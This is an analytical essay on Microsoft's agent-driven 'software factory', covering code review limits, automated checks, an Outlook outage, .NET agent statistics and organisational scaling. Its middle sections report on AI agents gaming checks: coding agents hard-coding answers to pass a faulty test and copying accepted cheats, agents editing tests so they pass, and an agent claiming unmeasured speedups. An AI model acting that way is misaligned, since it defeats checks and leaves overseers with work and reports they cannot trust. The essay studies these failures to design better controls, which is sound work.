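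Suppose nine engineers run agents that produce 300 code changes a day. Reading a change carefully takes ten minutes, and each engineer can spare three hours a day, enough for 18 changes. The team then reads 162 changes, and the other 138, or 46%, go through unread. If better agents double the output to 600, the team still reads 162, and the unread share rises to 73%.

At the Cowork team's 1,211 changes in a day, the unread share would be 87%. Reading everything would take 68 engineers on the same terms, which would defeat the purpose of a small team. Suppose one unread change in a hundred contains a mistake that the automatic checks miss. About ten mistakes a day would then reach the main branch. Improving the checks enough to halve that rate would prevent about five of them. To prevent five by reading, the team would need some 29 more engineers, even if they caught every mistake in the changes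 they read. The one-in-a-hundred rate is an assumption, but the comparison shows why such a team puts its effort into the checks.

Other teams face milder versions of the problem. Constantin (2026) reported in *GitHub Universe* that agents start 40% of the pull requests on GitHub. Microsoft's .NET team found that its bottleneck had moved from writing code to reviewing it, according to a summary on daily.dev. Bozarth says teams lack confidence in changes more than they lack time to read them, since reading is only one way to become confident in a change.

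### What each kind of check catches and misses

A test runs the code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. Tests are good at catching changes that break working features, and a computer can repeat them a thousand times a day. They miss problems their author did not think of. Doubrovkine (2026), a software engineer, used agents to upgrade a batch of the outside packages in his team's code. Two of the upgrades broke features so subtly that the integration tests, which check whether the parts work together, still passed. His colleagues lost a lot of time finding out why the features had broken.

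Agents often write the tests as well as the code. About two thirds of the lines that the coding agent added to .NET were test code, and daily.dev notes that such tests can encode incorrect behaviour. An agent that misunderstands a specification may make the same mistake in both the code and the test, in which case the test will pass despite the error.

Static analysis examines code without running it, as compilers and linters do. It can find a forbidden dependency or a value of the wrong type even in parts of a program that no test reaches. But it cannot show whether the program does what its users need. It would have missed Cowork's failure to fetch the second page of a list of mail folders, because a request for one page is valid code.

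A second model can compare the code with the specification and point out a case that both the code and the tests leave out. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an AI reviewer that approved only one of 172 solutions that broke the rules. But a second model may also miss the same errors as the first. On buckleyPLANET, Buckley calls one model's approval of another's work a "group chat", a phrase from a developer who posts as Arcos. The phrase undersells how well such reviewers can do, but Buckley is right that an approval is not proof, because nobody knows in advance which approval will be wrong.

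In a staged release, engineers give the new version to a small share of users first and extend it to the rest if nothing goes wrong. They may also put a new feature behind a flag, a switch that turns it off without another release. A staged release catches problems that appear only with real users and traffic, though the first users run into those problems. It works best for quick, obvious failures such as a crash, which shows up in the measurements within minutes. It is less effective when an assistant overlooks one mail folder, because the user may never find out.

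Buckley recommends using an exception report to decide what people read. Someone first writes down the standard, a check compares each piece of work with it, and a person reads only what failed. Arcos used to limit himself to a few agents because he had to read everything they wrote. He then ran 30 agents with a system of this kind, reading four reports and opening only the work that had not passed. Results from Microsoft's .NET team also support the Cowork engineers' practice of picking out risky changes to read, since the .NET agent succeeded 84.7% of the time at cleaning up and removing code, but only 54.5% of the time at making code faster. The .NET team merged 535 of 878 pull requests, so review was clearly not a formality, although some of the others may still have been open.

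If engineers read only the exceptions, they never see a bad change that passes by mistake. Reading a random sample of the passing changes would show how often this happens. If one in a hundred is bad, an engineer who reads 20 a day will find about one a week.

### How to test a check

Brekelmans includes testing the checks among the Cowork team's six practices. An engineer can do this by running a check on work with a known fault and seeing whether it catches the fault. For the mail folder bug, that means removing the fix and rerunning the new test. If the test still passes, perhaps because the test mailbox has only eight folders, it is useless for catching this bug. Mutation testing tools automate this by putting small faults into a program and counting how many the tests detect. Engineers can test an AI reviewer in a similar way, by mixing a few deliberately bad changes in with the real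 ones.

A check can also flag too much acceptable work, and the flagged items then accumulate until people start approving them without a proper look. In Vaid's first experiment, about 22% of the solutions that an automatic detector flagged as cheating were honest. In the next six experiments, after a revision, the figure was below 1%. Vaid could measure this because language models separately reviewed every flagged solution and a random tenth of the rest.

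Buckley's own test for a software factory, which again follows Arcos, starts from the premise that an agent saying it has finished doesn't prove that it has. Proof requires a check that can fail, since one that passes everything carries no information. The agent must also be unable to rewrite the check. An agent told to make the tests pass can do so by changing the tests, as McGoffin saw happen at GitHub, so the tests and merge rules have to be kept where the agent writing the code has no permission to change them.

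### Separating intelligence from authority

Protecting the tests is one example of a separation that Nadella recommended on the podcast. He had described it more fully in an essay posted on X on October 10. *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (Nadella, 2026) argues for separating "the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". Engineers can trace ordinary software's behavior to a particular piece of code, but not a model's. He would therefore treat a model like an employee with access to important systems, who may mean well but still make a mistake or come under someone else's control. Companies give such employees an identity, limit what they can access and log what they do.

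Nadella favours having models test one another, but he warns that this can produce "nested black boxes", so the controls on what a model may do must be outside that model.

In a software factory, the agent that writes a change should not be able to merge it on its own, edit the tests that check it, or hold the passwords to the live product. A fixed rule or a person should decide those things. *Microsoft Declares “Code Red” After Disastrous Outage* (Landymore, 2026) notes that Meta and Amazon have both already had critical incidents after an agent malfunctioned or somebody used one recklessly.

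The advice covers less when an agent's output is software. Limits on the agent apply while it works, but the code it writes runs with the product's permissions, which in Cowork's case can include access to a customer's mail. An agent that has never had access to anyone's mailbox can still write code that sends a message to the wrong person. Separation limits what agents do directly, but the team still needs good checks on what they write. The advice also suits Microsoft's business, since the company sells software for permissions and logging, but it is still sound. Nadella traces the underlying principle to information security in the 1970s.

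### How cheating spreads among agents

An agent that cannot rewrite a test may still pass it without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. Vaid, of Harvard Business School, studied how reward hacking spreads, using 17 preregistered experiments (the plan for each was filed before it started). The experiments involved six commercial models and 20,111 agents. Each model session that hands in work counts as one agent, and is counted again in every round.

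Each agent received a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of the test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Cheating meant passing the faulty test anyway, typically with code that checked for the test's input and returned the wrong answer. In the team experiments, agents could also open a record of their teammates' code from the previous round. In most versions, the record labelled code "accepted" if it had passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it had not.

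When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Once an accepted cheat was in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

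The experiment with the AI reviewer comes closest to a factory in which agents review each other. The reviewer rejected almost every cheat, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated as well, although the rejection was nearly always beside it. Rejecting bad code keeps it out of the product, but if other agents can still read the rejected attempt, they can learn a method that works on the test. Closed pull requests and shared notes are obvious places for this to happen.

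Timing also matters. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents still cheated if the record had no labels, compared with 82% if the cheat was already labeled as accepted. Vaid therefore recommends running hidden tests and getting warnings to the team before any work is accepted. Later corrections help less. Adding a line that said an audit had reversed the acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%.

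Giving each task to a fresh agent may help more. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

None of these rates is a forecast for a working factory. Every problem in the team experiments had a broken test, while most tests in a real repository are presumably right. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, set only programming tasks, and ran the first 14 experiments on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, which accounts for about 80% of the agents. The cheating in the large networks did not carry over to a second problem, where all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

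Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. In another study, which Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied such tricks far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking may depend on the set-up. A factory needs agents that behave as Opus 5.5 did, but reporting a broken test is useful only if the report reaches someone who can repair it. An exception report should probably include the faulty checks that agents report, as well as the agents' work that fails a check.

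### The Outlook outage

Microsoft's own checks failed seriously on the day Nadella recorded the podcast. Many customers could not reach their email from 16:20 UTC on November 12 until 16:10 the next day, according to the timeline in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Nothing published so far ties the outage to agent-written code or to the Cowork team.

The fault was in a July update for the gateway servers that carry traffic to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the update passed its load tests and ran worldwide for more than three months. But under certain loads, parts of Windows competed for the same lock, which keeps two tasks from changing the same data at once, until the server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem was worse on newer machines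 with more processor cores, and Microsoft had tested mainly on weaker ones. Spiker (2026) reports in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* that the test labs also had a different mix of traffic from the live service.

In its final report of November 20, Microsoft (2026) lists three conditions that triggered the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the Exchange gateways, and North American use was at its peak. When one server stopped responding, its traffic moved to the next, and within two hours more than 80% of the servers had failed.

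Nadella told Sorkin that this was a "latent bug" and "one of those perfect storms", in quotations that Constantin collected. Later that day, he was more critical of Microsoft on CNBC, saying, "Of course, we should have done the testing before," and that the company should have had bulkheads, barriers that stop a local failure from becoming global. The CNBC answer fits the evidence better. By Microsoft's own account, the three conditions together were within normal operating limits, so the combination was not very unusual.

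Microsoft has explicitly denied that agents were involved. Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365* quotes a November 13 statement that the problem was "not related to cyber or AI / agents". The company had not finished its review by then, which weakens the statement a little. But the denial still stood on November 24, four days after the final report, in both Reuters' *Microsoft declares 'Code Red' after historic outage, internal memos show* (2026) and Castro's *Microsoft declared a "code red." Here's what that actually means* (2026). Outsiders cannot inspect the code, so they have to rely on Microsoft's account.

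The outage is still relevant to software factories because the defect got past checks that factories rely on. The load tests passed, but they ran on the wrong machines. The defect then went unnoticed through months of production use because the conditions that triggered it had not yet coincided. By the time they did, the change was too old to undo quickly with the usual rollbacks and feature flags. A person who read the July code line by line might well have missed the problem too.

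Recovery also depends on much more than writing a repair. According to the memos that Reuters saw, the engineers exchanged over 11,000 messages in 11 chats, with the diagnostic data scattered across systems. In another recent incident, an urgent fix took five to six days to reach every part of the service. Agents that write a repair in ten minutes would hardly have shortened that rollout. Microsoft now wants to resolve worldwide incidents within an hour, and plans to have agents help its engineers diagnose them.

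### Defects and incidents in teams that use agents

Companies that count their failures provide better evidence on agent-written code. Honeycomb had about 18.5 incidents a quarter in 2024. In the first quarter of 2026 it had 32, a smaller increase than in merged changes, which had grown to about 2.5 times their old level. In the second quarter it had 53 incidents. Over the two quarters, incidents averaged 2.3 times the 2024 rate, so the average change was about as risky as before, but there were many more changes.

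That result is respectable for the agents but mixed for Honeycomb's customers, who are affected by the total number of incidents, not the number per change. Fong-Jones writes that none of the incidents was a spectacular AI-caused failure, such as a deleted database, and credits the barriers between components, gradual deployment and narrow permissions. The extra incidents still put a real strain on the teams that handled them.

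Intercom's results are clearer evidence for the practice. By April its systems were approving 19.2% of pull requests with no person involved, after Intercom had checked with its auditors that automatic approvals leave the evidence they expect. Its engineers reverted 0.53% of AI-written backend changes, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. For the frontend, the part users see, the rates were 0.22% and 2%. Downtime from faulty changes fell by 35% while Intercom doubled how often it deployed.

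Fong-Jones, who relays these figures, warns that people may be left with the harder changes, which would raise their revert rate. This could explain much of the tenfold gap. The fall in downtime is stronger evidence because it covers all changes, whoever wrote them, although Intercom was also improving other parts of its engineering at the time.

At Intercom's two backend revert rates, a day with 1,211 changes would lead to about six reverts or about 65. Microsoft has not published Cowork's revert rate, and even a low rate would reflect only the mistakes that somebody noticed.

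## Whether the model extends to a company of 223,000

Even a very low revert rate would show only that one small team can work this way. Fortune's word "template" implies something about the rest of Microsoft, and it could mean at least three things. Every team might shrink to about 11 people. Microsoft might reorganise its teams around agents, whatever their size. Or most employees, in any occupation, might direct agents instead of doing the work themselves. Any of these could happen without the others. A sales office could keep its 40 people and change their work, and an accountant could direct agents in a department that nobody has reorganised.

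Nadella's words give the least support to shrinking the workforce, since his remark about 11 developers did not mention cutting any team. On the podcast he said Microsoft wanted its 200,000 people "flourishing, all of them, and growing even", in Arshad's transcription, but "configured in different ways". "Growing" could refer to headcount or to careers. 虎嗅网 translates it as career growth, but Nadella's next phrase, "the 200,000 people at Microsoft and growing", sounds more like headcount. Either way, he was expressing a wish, and a growing company could keep its teams small by having more of them.

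Reorganisation has the best support. It is the plain meaning of "configured in different ways", and it fits the rest of the podcast. In 虎嗅网's translation, Nadella rejects the idea of a separate AI innovation group that leaves everyone else in the old world, and says all the core engineering teams must use the new tools on their existing systems. In June, Microsoft (2026) set the similar goal that "every team works side by side with agents" in the first post of its Customer Zero series. The post describes Microsoft as moving from a software factory to an "AI and agent factory", so the company's terminology is not yet settled.

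The prediction that most people will direct agents is based on a single sentence about indirection in "all jobs". Taken literally, that sentence supports the prediction, but Nadella's example came from software.

He did not spell out an argument that leads from Cowork to the rest of Microsoft. A reasonable reconstruction has five premises:

1. The Cowork team shipped a good product fast.
2. Its way of working made this possible, and not its choice of people, its empty repository or privileged access to models.
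3. Other software work is similar enough for the same method to succeed.
4. Other occupations are similar enough too.
5. Microsoft can coordinate many such teams without losing what each of them gains.

Anyone who believes the prediction about all jobs needs to consider the whole list of occupations, including those that a reorganisation of only the engineering teams could leave out.

### A good product, shipped fast

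The team clearly worked quickly, going from its first commit to a worldwide release in about five months. A sceptic could object that the nine engineers did an integration job, connecting another company's agent to systems that other groups maintain, and that nobody outside Microsoft has measured how often the result fails.

Both points are fair, but the premise is probably still true. Integration is a large part of software teams' work at any big company, so it hardly makes Cowork a special case. The team also replaced the runtime while customers were using the product. And for the argument to hold, Cowork only has to be about as good as a conventional team's first release, which is not a very high standard.

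### The method or the circumstances

The Cowork engineers were experienced, started with no old code, and had Anthropic's help early on. If these advantages explain most of the team's speed, a team that copies only its practices will not work as fast.

Stephen Toub's *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* describes the experience of Microsoft's .NET team. Seventy engineers gave the agent at least one task. The ten who used it most had a success rate of 69.2%, and the other 60 had a rate of 66.1%, so long practice with the agent seems to matter little. But all 70 were good engineers with maintainer rights in one of Microsoft's most demanding repositories, so the comparison doesn't show how an average programmer would do.

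The engineers differed much more in how often they used the agent. The top ten made about 58% of the requests, and two people made 28%. Use has been similarly uneven among OpenAI's researchers, who have as much access to strong models as anyone. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a few of them seemed comfortable with many agents, while most used agents "more sparingly and hesitantly". So people do not pick up this way of working just by being around colleagues who use it, and a company that wants it everywhere has to teach it.

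Starting with an empty repository may be less of an advantage than it seems, because the newer projects in Microsoft's figures did not consistently have higher success rates. Toub compares the .NET runtime, where the agent's success rate was 67.9%, with a much newer project, a C# toolkit for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. The toolkit's rate was 77.3%, and its median pull request took 17 hours to finish, compared with 50 for the runtime. But Aspire, which dates only from 2023, had the lowest rate of the seven repositories, at 64.8%, while Roslyn, which contains the C# and Visual Basic compilers and has decades of history, reached 74.7%.

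A product's age alone evidently doesn't determine how well it suits agents. The toolkit is small, and much of the work on it is implementing a published specification, so an agent has less to guess. An old product with precise specifications could suit agents better than a new one whose owners are still arguing about what it should do.

Privileged access probably matters least by now, because Anthropic and OpenAI sell their models widely. Model strength still matters a great deal. The same six practices would presumably have achieved much less in October 2025, when Brekelmans thought the models were too weak for such a product.

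Microsoft could settle much of this by picking ordinary teams at random, giving half of them the Cowork team's models, token budget and training, and comparing what the two halves ship over six months. It does not seem to have published such a comparison. A reasonable guess is that the method and the models together account for most of the team's results, and that having senior engineers and a clean start sped up the work by an amount nobody has measured.

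### Ten months in an old codebase

Most of Microsoft's engineers maintain existing software. The .NET runtime, for example, is hard to maintain because its repository has 14 million lines and conventions that go back decades. It also has to work on Windows, Linux, Apple's systems and Android, and most of Microsoft's own services run on it.

Between May 19, 2025, and March 22, 2026, the .NET engineers asked the agent for 878 pull requests. They merged 535, closed 253 and still had 90 open when Toub collected the data. Microsoft calculates the success rate as merged pull requests divided by all those merged or closed, which gives the 67.9%. For pull requests written by Microsoft's own people it was 87.1%. The rate for the agent depended heavily on the task:

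| Type of task | Pull requests | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Removal and cleanup | 77 | 84.7% |
| Testing | 99 | 75.6% |
| Refactoring | 86 | 69.7% |
| Bug fixes | 317 | 69.4% |
| Documentation | 52 | 68.1% |
| Updates and upgrades | 44 | 67.4% |
| New features | 131 | 64.5% |
| Performance | 46 | 54.5% |

The agent did best where an engineer could say exactly what the finished change should look like. Deleting obsolete code, for example, is tedious, but everyone agrees on when it is done. Performance work requires measuring whether a change makes the program faster, and the agent would report that code ran twice as fast without having measured it. The engineers later taught it to run an existing benchmarking program and read the results, which has started to help.

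The agent was weakest at design. One request to use a Windows encryption library took more than 20 commits and produced a tangle of special cases for different platforms, and the engineers eventually closed it. Toub came to regard the agent as excellent at carrying out well-specified changes, very good at investigating problems, and relatively poor at working out a solution's architecture.

Preparation made a large difference, though its size is less certain than the headline figures suggest. At first the agent had no instructions for building the program, and a firewall stopped it from downloading the packages it needed, so it submitted code that it had never compiled. Its success rate was 38.1% before the first fixes and 69% afterwards. But the earlier figure comes from at most 24 pull requests, the number engineers requested in all of May 2025, and the later one covers many months in which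 the models also improved. The rate reached 69% as early as June, on just 13 pull requests, then fell to around 60% from August to October before settling near 70%.

This is still good news for anyone who wants to extend the model, because any team can write down how to build and test a program, and the instructions also help new employees.

People did a lot of the remaining work. Just over half of the merged pull requests contained code that an engineer had added directly, about five times the rate for pull requests that people had written. When engineers added code, 86% of the decided pull requests succeeded, compared with 55% when they didn't. Engineers presumably helped the more promising attempts, so the difference doesn't cleanly measure the value of their help. These figures do suggest that work credited to the agent was often mostly, rather than entirely, written by it.

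The hardest problem for an old and critical codebase is that its owners insist on reading every change. On a flight to Redmond in January, Toub opened nine pull requests from his phone. Seven were eventually merged, but each of the nine needed 30 to 60 minutes of careful review, so he had created five to nine hours of work for his colleagues. A week later, three were still open. An AI model sorted the 253 closed pull requests by cause, attributing 112 to a lack of review within 30 days and only 41 to a wrong approach.

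The Cowork team avoids this by letting routine changes through on automated checks. Toub rules that out for .NET. He wants experienced people to look at the changes, and hopes for tools that direct their attention to the parts that need it. As long as the .NET team keeps to that standard, how much its reviewers can check limits how much it can merge, however many agents it runs.

The .NET team still benefited from the agent. One in five of the agent's pull requests that addressed a recorded issue dealt with one more than two years old, which engineers had agreed to fix but never got round to. The team later reversed three of the agent's 535 merged changes, or 0.6%, compared with 0.8% of all others. The method therefore carries over to old software in the sense that agents do useful work there at an acceptable quality, but the .NET team has not matched the Cowork team's pace.

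### Trials of developer productivity

Toub's figures don't show how much time the agent saved, because the engineers chose which tasks to give it. Randomised trials avoid this problem, though the best ones tested older tools.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker et al., 2025) reports a trial in which the research group METR paid 16 experienced programmers to complete 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. They took 19% longer with AI, though they had expected it to save 24% of their time and afterwards still believed it had saved 20%. Agents have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date. The programmers' mistake about their own speed is more worrying, because most claims about small teams with agents, including estimates of how long the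 work would have taken by hand, come from the people who did the work.

METR ran a second trial in late 2025 and reported the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. METR thought the real saving was larger because some programmers refused to take part if they might have to work without AI, and others held back the tasks they most wanted to use it for.

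*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui et al., 2025) has a much larger sample, combining experiments on 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Developers with access to GitHub Copilot's code completion finished about 26% more tasks, and the less experienced gained the most. Code completion is a much weaker tool than an agent, but this is the only one of the three studies that included ordinary teams inside Microsoft. Its result is much closer to Intercom's aim of doubling output than to a tenfold gain.

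Nobody seems to have run such a trial on a software factory. It would be difficult because the factory changes how a whole team works, so researchers would have to randomly assign teams rather than tasks.

### Uneven results at OpenAI

Agents are improving quickly but remain uneven, according to newer OpenAI figures reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). From March to October, the share of the company's research tasks that agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The .NET team's data stop in March, so its agent would probably do better now.

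The averages hide wide variation between tasks, which OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls a "jagged frontier". Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) highlights the same contrast. Serving code is probably closer than monitoring to what the Cowork engineers build, a backend that has to run agents for many customers at once.

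A 25% success rate would be unacceptable for an employee working alone, but it is less of a problem for a factory. If each attempt had an independent one-in-four chance of success and a reliable check picked out the good ones, four attempts would produce at least one success 68% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since an agent that misunderstands a task once will often do so again, and real checks miss errors. Still, a team could get good results from unreliable agents, though it would need a task it can specify precisely, a check it trusts and enough money to cover the failed attempts.

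Money may be the tighter limit. Udinmwen reports that some of OpenAI's researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day. At that rate, one person would use about $5.5 million worth over 240 working days.

### Sales offices, data centers and Windows

All of this concerns a minority of Microsoft's employees. In its annual report for the year to June 2024, Microsoft counted 228,000 employees, with about 86,000 in operations (which includes product support and consulting), 81,000 in product research and development, 45,000 in sales and marketing, and 16,000 in general administration. The total has since fallen to 223,000. If the shares have not shifted much, about 79,000 of those employees develop products, and some of them are designers or managers who never wrote code.

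A software factory works because a computer can run the product, compare the result with a specification and undo a mistake, usually within minutes. Some other work has these features. Nadella's example on the podcast, in 虎嗅网's translation, is the Xbox team, which must make decisions about many player comments. He would use a small decision model that gives a probability for each judgement and costs less to run than a large model that writes new code each time. A person could then review only the uncertain cases, much as engineers read only the exceptions.

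A sales team could use agents for much of its day to research customers, prepare proposals and draft messages. Some of this work is easy to check. buckleyPLANET suggests a written standard for customer emails, requiring every message to refer to the right account and make no commitments on price. An automated check can enforce that. But the email is meant to produce a sale, which may come nine months later or never, for reasons that have little to do with the wording. The team can't run the same negotiation a thousand times to see which version works, and it can't take back a message that has offended a customer.

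Nadella's account of customer-facing work is more about merging jobs than about factories. He describes the old arrangement as a chain of salesperson, pre-sales staff, technical support and customer success team. He wants people in these roles to go through the same mentoring programme as software engineers, and says LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, has combined such roles under the title "full-stack builder". Fewer handovers could well help customers, which would support the idea of reorganised teams. Merging jobs would also work to some extent even if agents stopped improving.

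A data-center crew is a poorer fit. Agents can read the sensors, work out which drive is about to fail, order the replacement and schedule the job, but a person still has to walk to the rack and change the drive. A technician who pulls out the wrong cable cannot undo the mistake the way a developer can revert code. A team of 11 that looks after a building around the clock also has only two or three people on each shift, whatever software it uses. The relationship Nadella predicts, in which people direct agents, could even reverse here. An agent would decide what to do next and a person would carry it out, which is also a form of indirection.

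Perhaps Nadella meant only that nearly everyone at Microsoft has some work that agents can do. The technician, for example, would direct an agent to write the incident report. That is plausible, but it makes the prediction about "all jobs" much weaker, because the technician would hand over only paperwork. The Cowork engineers handed over most of the coding, which used to be the core of their job.

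Maintaining Windows is software work, so it should be the easiest of these cases. The Windows team is under heavy pressure to fix security flaws now that people use AI to find them. Nadella says the hard part of the team's planned factory is making each patch fit the existing system for compiling, packaging and testing Windows. The .NET engineers had a related problem because their agent ran on Linux. It could write code for Windows but not compile or test it, so people had to pass the failures back to it.

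Customers also limit how far the model extends. Microsoft urges them to install security updates as soon as possible, but accepts that many organisations must assess the risk, test the update and prioritise machines beforehand. A hospital that needs a week to test a patch will still need a week if agents wrote it in ten minutes. If Microsoft produced five times as many patches, the hospital's staff could become the bottleneck. The Cowork team can release changes to its own servers many times a day, but most of the Windows team's work has to run on customers' computers.

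### Coordinating 20,000 teams

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system in the 1960s, explained in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that large teams slow down because the number of possible links between people grows faster than the number of people. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible links, since each person can talk to n − 1 others and each link joins two people. A team of 11 has 55 possible links. A team of 50 has 1,225, more than 20 times as many for less than five times the people.

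This is a strong argument for small teams, and it may explain part of the Cowork team's speed. If agents let 11 engineers do the work of 50, the team avoids most of the meetings that 50 people would need, as well as most of the coding by hand. The agents also have to keep track of each other's changes, but they can do that through the repository.

Coordination between teams would become a problem if all of Microsoft worked this way. Its 223,000 employees would make about 20,300 teams of 11. There would be only 1.1 million links between teammates, compared with almost 25 billion possible pairs of employees across the company, but there would also be 205 million pairs of teams. Constantin (2026), in *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot*, reported in June that Copilot's head, Jacob Andreou, oversaw 11,000 people and was merging the consumer and business teams. Those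 11,000 people alone would make 1,000 teams of 11, with about 500,000 pairs of teams.

Brooks's formula gives the number of possible links, but no sensible company uses them all. If each coordinator handles ten teams or ten lower-level coordinators, about 2,250 coordinators, or 1% of the workforce, can connect all 20,300 teams. Microsoft surely has more managers than that already. Brooks recommended a structure close to Nadella's example, a "surgical team" of ten based on a proposal by Harlan Mills of IBM. One chief programmer designs and writes the program, and the others assist. Brooks argued that on a project of 200 people, only the 20 chiefs would then have to agree on the design.

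But an org chart does not show which products depend on each other. Cowork needs Microsoft's mail, file and compliance systems, and the groups that run them have many other internal customers. If every team merged changes at the Cowork team's October 21 rate, and one change in a thousand altered something another team relied on, each team would make 1.2 such changes a day. A team that depended on five others would have to adapt to six a day. The one in a thousand and the five are guesses, but releasing hourly instead of monthly can turn harmless dependencies into a constant interruption.

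Agents could do much of the adapting. The older remedy is to keep the interfaces between teams stable and let each team change whatever it likes behind them. Cowork benefited from this when it used Graph. But somebody has to design such interfaces and refuse changes to them, and a team that needs a change will have to wait for people outside its own 11 developers.

Shared systems also come under strain in ways that no single team can see. Nadella said on the podcast that so many coding agents were using GitHub that it had to rework its protocol for moving code and the way it stores repositories. The November outage began with a combination of ordinary conditions. More small teams making more changes would create more such combinations, and people who look at the whole service would need to prevent them.

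Equipping 79,000 product developers would also cost about $34 billion a year at public prices, based on the earlier estimate from GitHub's port of about $430,000 in tokens per engineer per year. Microsoft may pay less than that, but it can't rent out the chips its own engineers are using. It can easily afford this for one prominent team, but it would want evidence of the benefits before paying for all its product developers.

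That return depends on what happens to the engineers a product no longer needs. Microsoft saves most on coordination if fewer people do the same work, such as 11 engineers building a product that used to take 50. If the other 39 stay, as Nadella says he would like, they can form three or four more teams, whose products will have to work with everyone else's. This could be an excellent result if Microsoft has enough good ideas for products. But it would have the token bill on top of the same payroll, and would have to sell enough of the new products to cover both.

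## What "got the memo" asks of Microsoft's employees

Nadella used "memo" as a figure of speech for a change in what the company expects. But Microsoft's managers have put some of their expectations about AI in writing, and reporters have seen a few of the messages.

### Emails, reviews and pay

The bluntest message came in June 2025, when Julia Liuson, who ran Microsoft's developer division, emailed managers that using AI was "no longer optional" and was "core to every role and every level". Business Insider saw the email, so this counts as documentary evidence. *‘No Longer Optional’* (Davis, 2025), HR Grapevine (2025) and Windows Central all relied on Business Insider for the email's contents, so they are not independent sources.

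The accounts differ on what Liuson wanted managers to do. Davis writes that reviews were to include the time employees spent using AI tools. In the quoted part of the email, AI is only part of a manager's "holistic reflections on an individual's performance and impact", which would not require counting anyone's hours. Business Insider also reported that Microsoft was considering a formal measure of AI use for the following fiscal year, but Microsoft does not seem to have confirmed that it introduced one.

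A usage measure would have the same weakness as a count of pull requests, because an employee could raise the figure by asking a model for unnecessary email summaries. Although Liuson wrote of "every role", she could set expectations only for her own part of the company, so her email is poor evidence of what Microsoft expected from its lawyers or salespeople.

Microsoft changed its pay rules in April 2026. According to HCAMag's *Microsoft offers to buy out 7% of its workforce as it pivots*, managers no longer have to tie stock awards to cash bonuses, and they choose from five pay options in annual reviews instead of nine. The reported changes don't mention AI, but they give managers more freedom over stock awards, and so over how much an employee's use of AI counts.

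Willingness to experiment with AI seems to have affected at least one employee's pay. According to Vibes' *Speed at all costs* (2026), a page written by an AI model, the New York Times reported on November 6 that it had seen a memo about an employee whose stock award was smaller partly because they had not consistently shown speed and a willingness to experiment, including with AI. The details are second-hand, and even if they are exact, they concern one person, and AI was only part of the reason.

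Nadella's own internal message of September 2026 was on a different subject. Bishop (2026), in *Internal memos*, reports that he wanted Microsoft to "build in public" and employees to do more to tell the company's story. Brekelmans' article about Cowork, published six weeks later, fits that request.

On the podcast, in 虎嗅网's translation, Nadella traced this idea to the team behind VS Code, Microsoft's free code editor. Its product managers took direction from users' daily complaints and proposed changes rather than from a vice president. He said Microsoft should have spread that practice further inside the company. VS Code is more than ten years old, so the present unevenness is not the first at Microsoft.

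### Who has changed and who hasn't

Microsoft's developer tools teams adopted AI early but still missed a change in how programmers would work. Nadella told Orosz that GitHub Copilot began with code completion, that the rival editor Cursor then built a strong agent mode, and that Microsoft matched it. He said that after Claude Code arrived, the IDE, the editing program where most programmers had spent their day, "kind of faded away" within about six months. Constantin reports that Nadella attributed this to Anthropic's model, which made the command line the natural place to work. His advice was "Don't be in love with what you built."

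Claude Code arrived in 2025, the same year as Liuson's email. The people who made Copilot would have scored well on any measure of AI use, but they were unprepared for the move from accepting a model's suggestions to handing it whole tasks. Usage figures would not have shown this gap. Nadella's admission also makes it harder to blame only slow teams, since the company's leaders had no quick answer either.

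Other groups were well ahead. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business Azure, and Scott Hanselman, a vice president who works with outside developers, describe two of them in *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*. They write that in one group, seven part-time engineers built a preview of an agent for Office in ten weeks. The preview had more than 110,000 lines of code, 98% of them AI-generated. The project seems to predate Cowork, so Nadella could have chosen an earlier and smaller example.

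Their second case is Aspire, whose developers first used chat assistants, then let agents open pull requests, and finally worked in what the two call "human-agent swarms". Yet Aspire had the lowest success rate of the repositories Toub compared. Its developers may have given the agent harder tasks, or enthusiasm for agents may do little to get the agents' changes merged.

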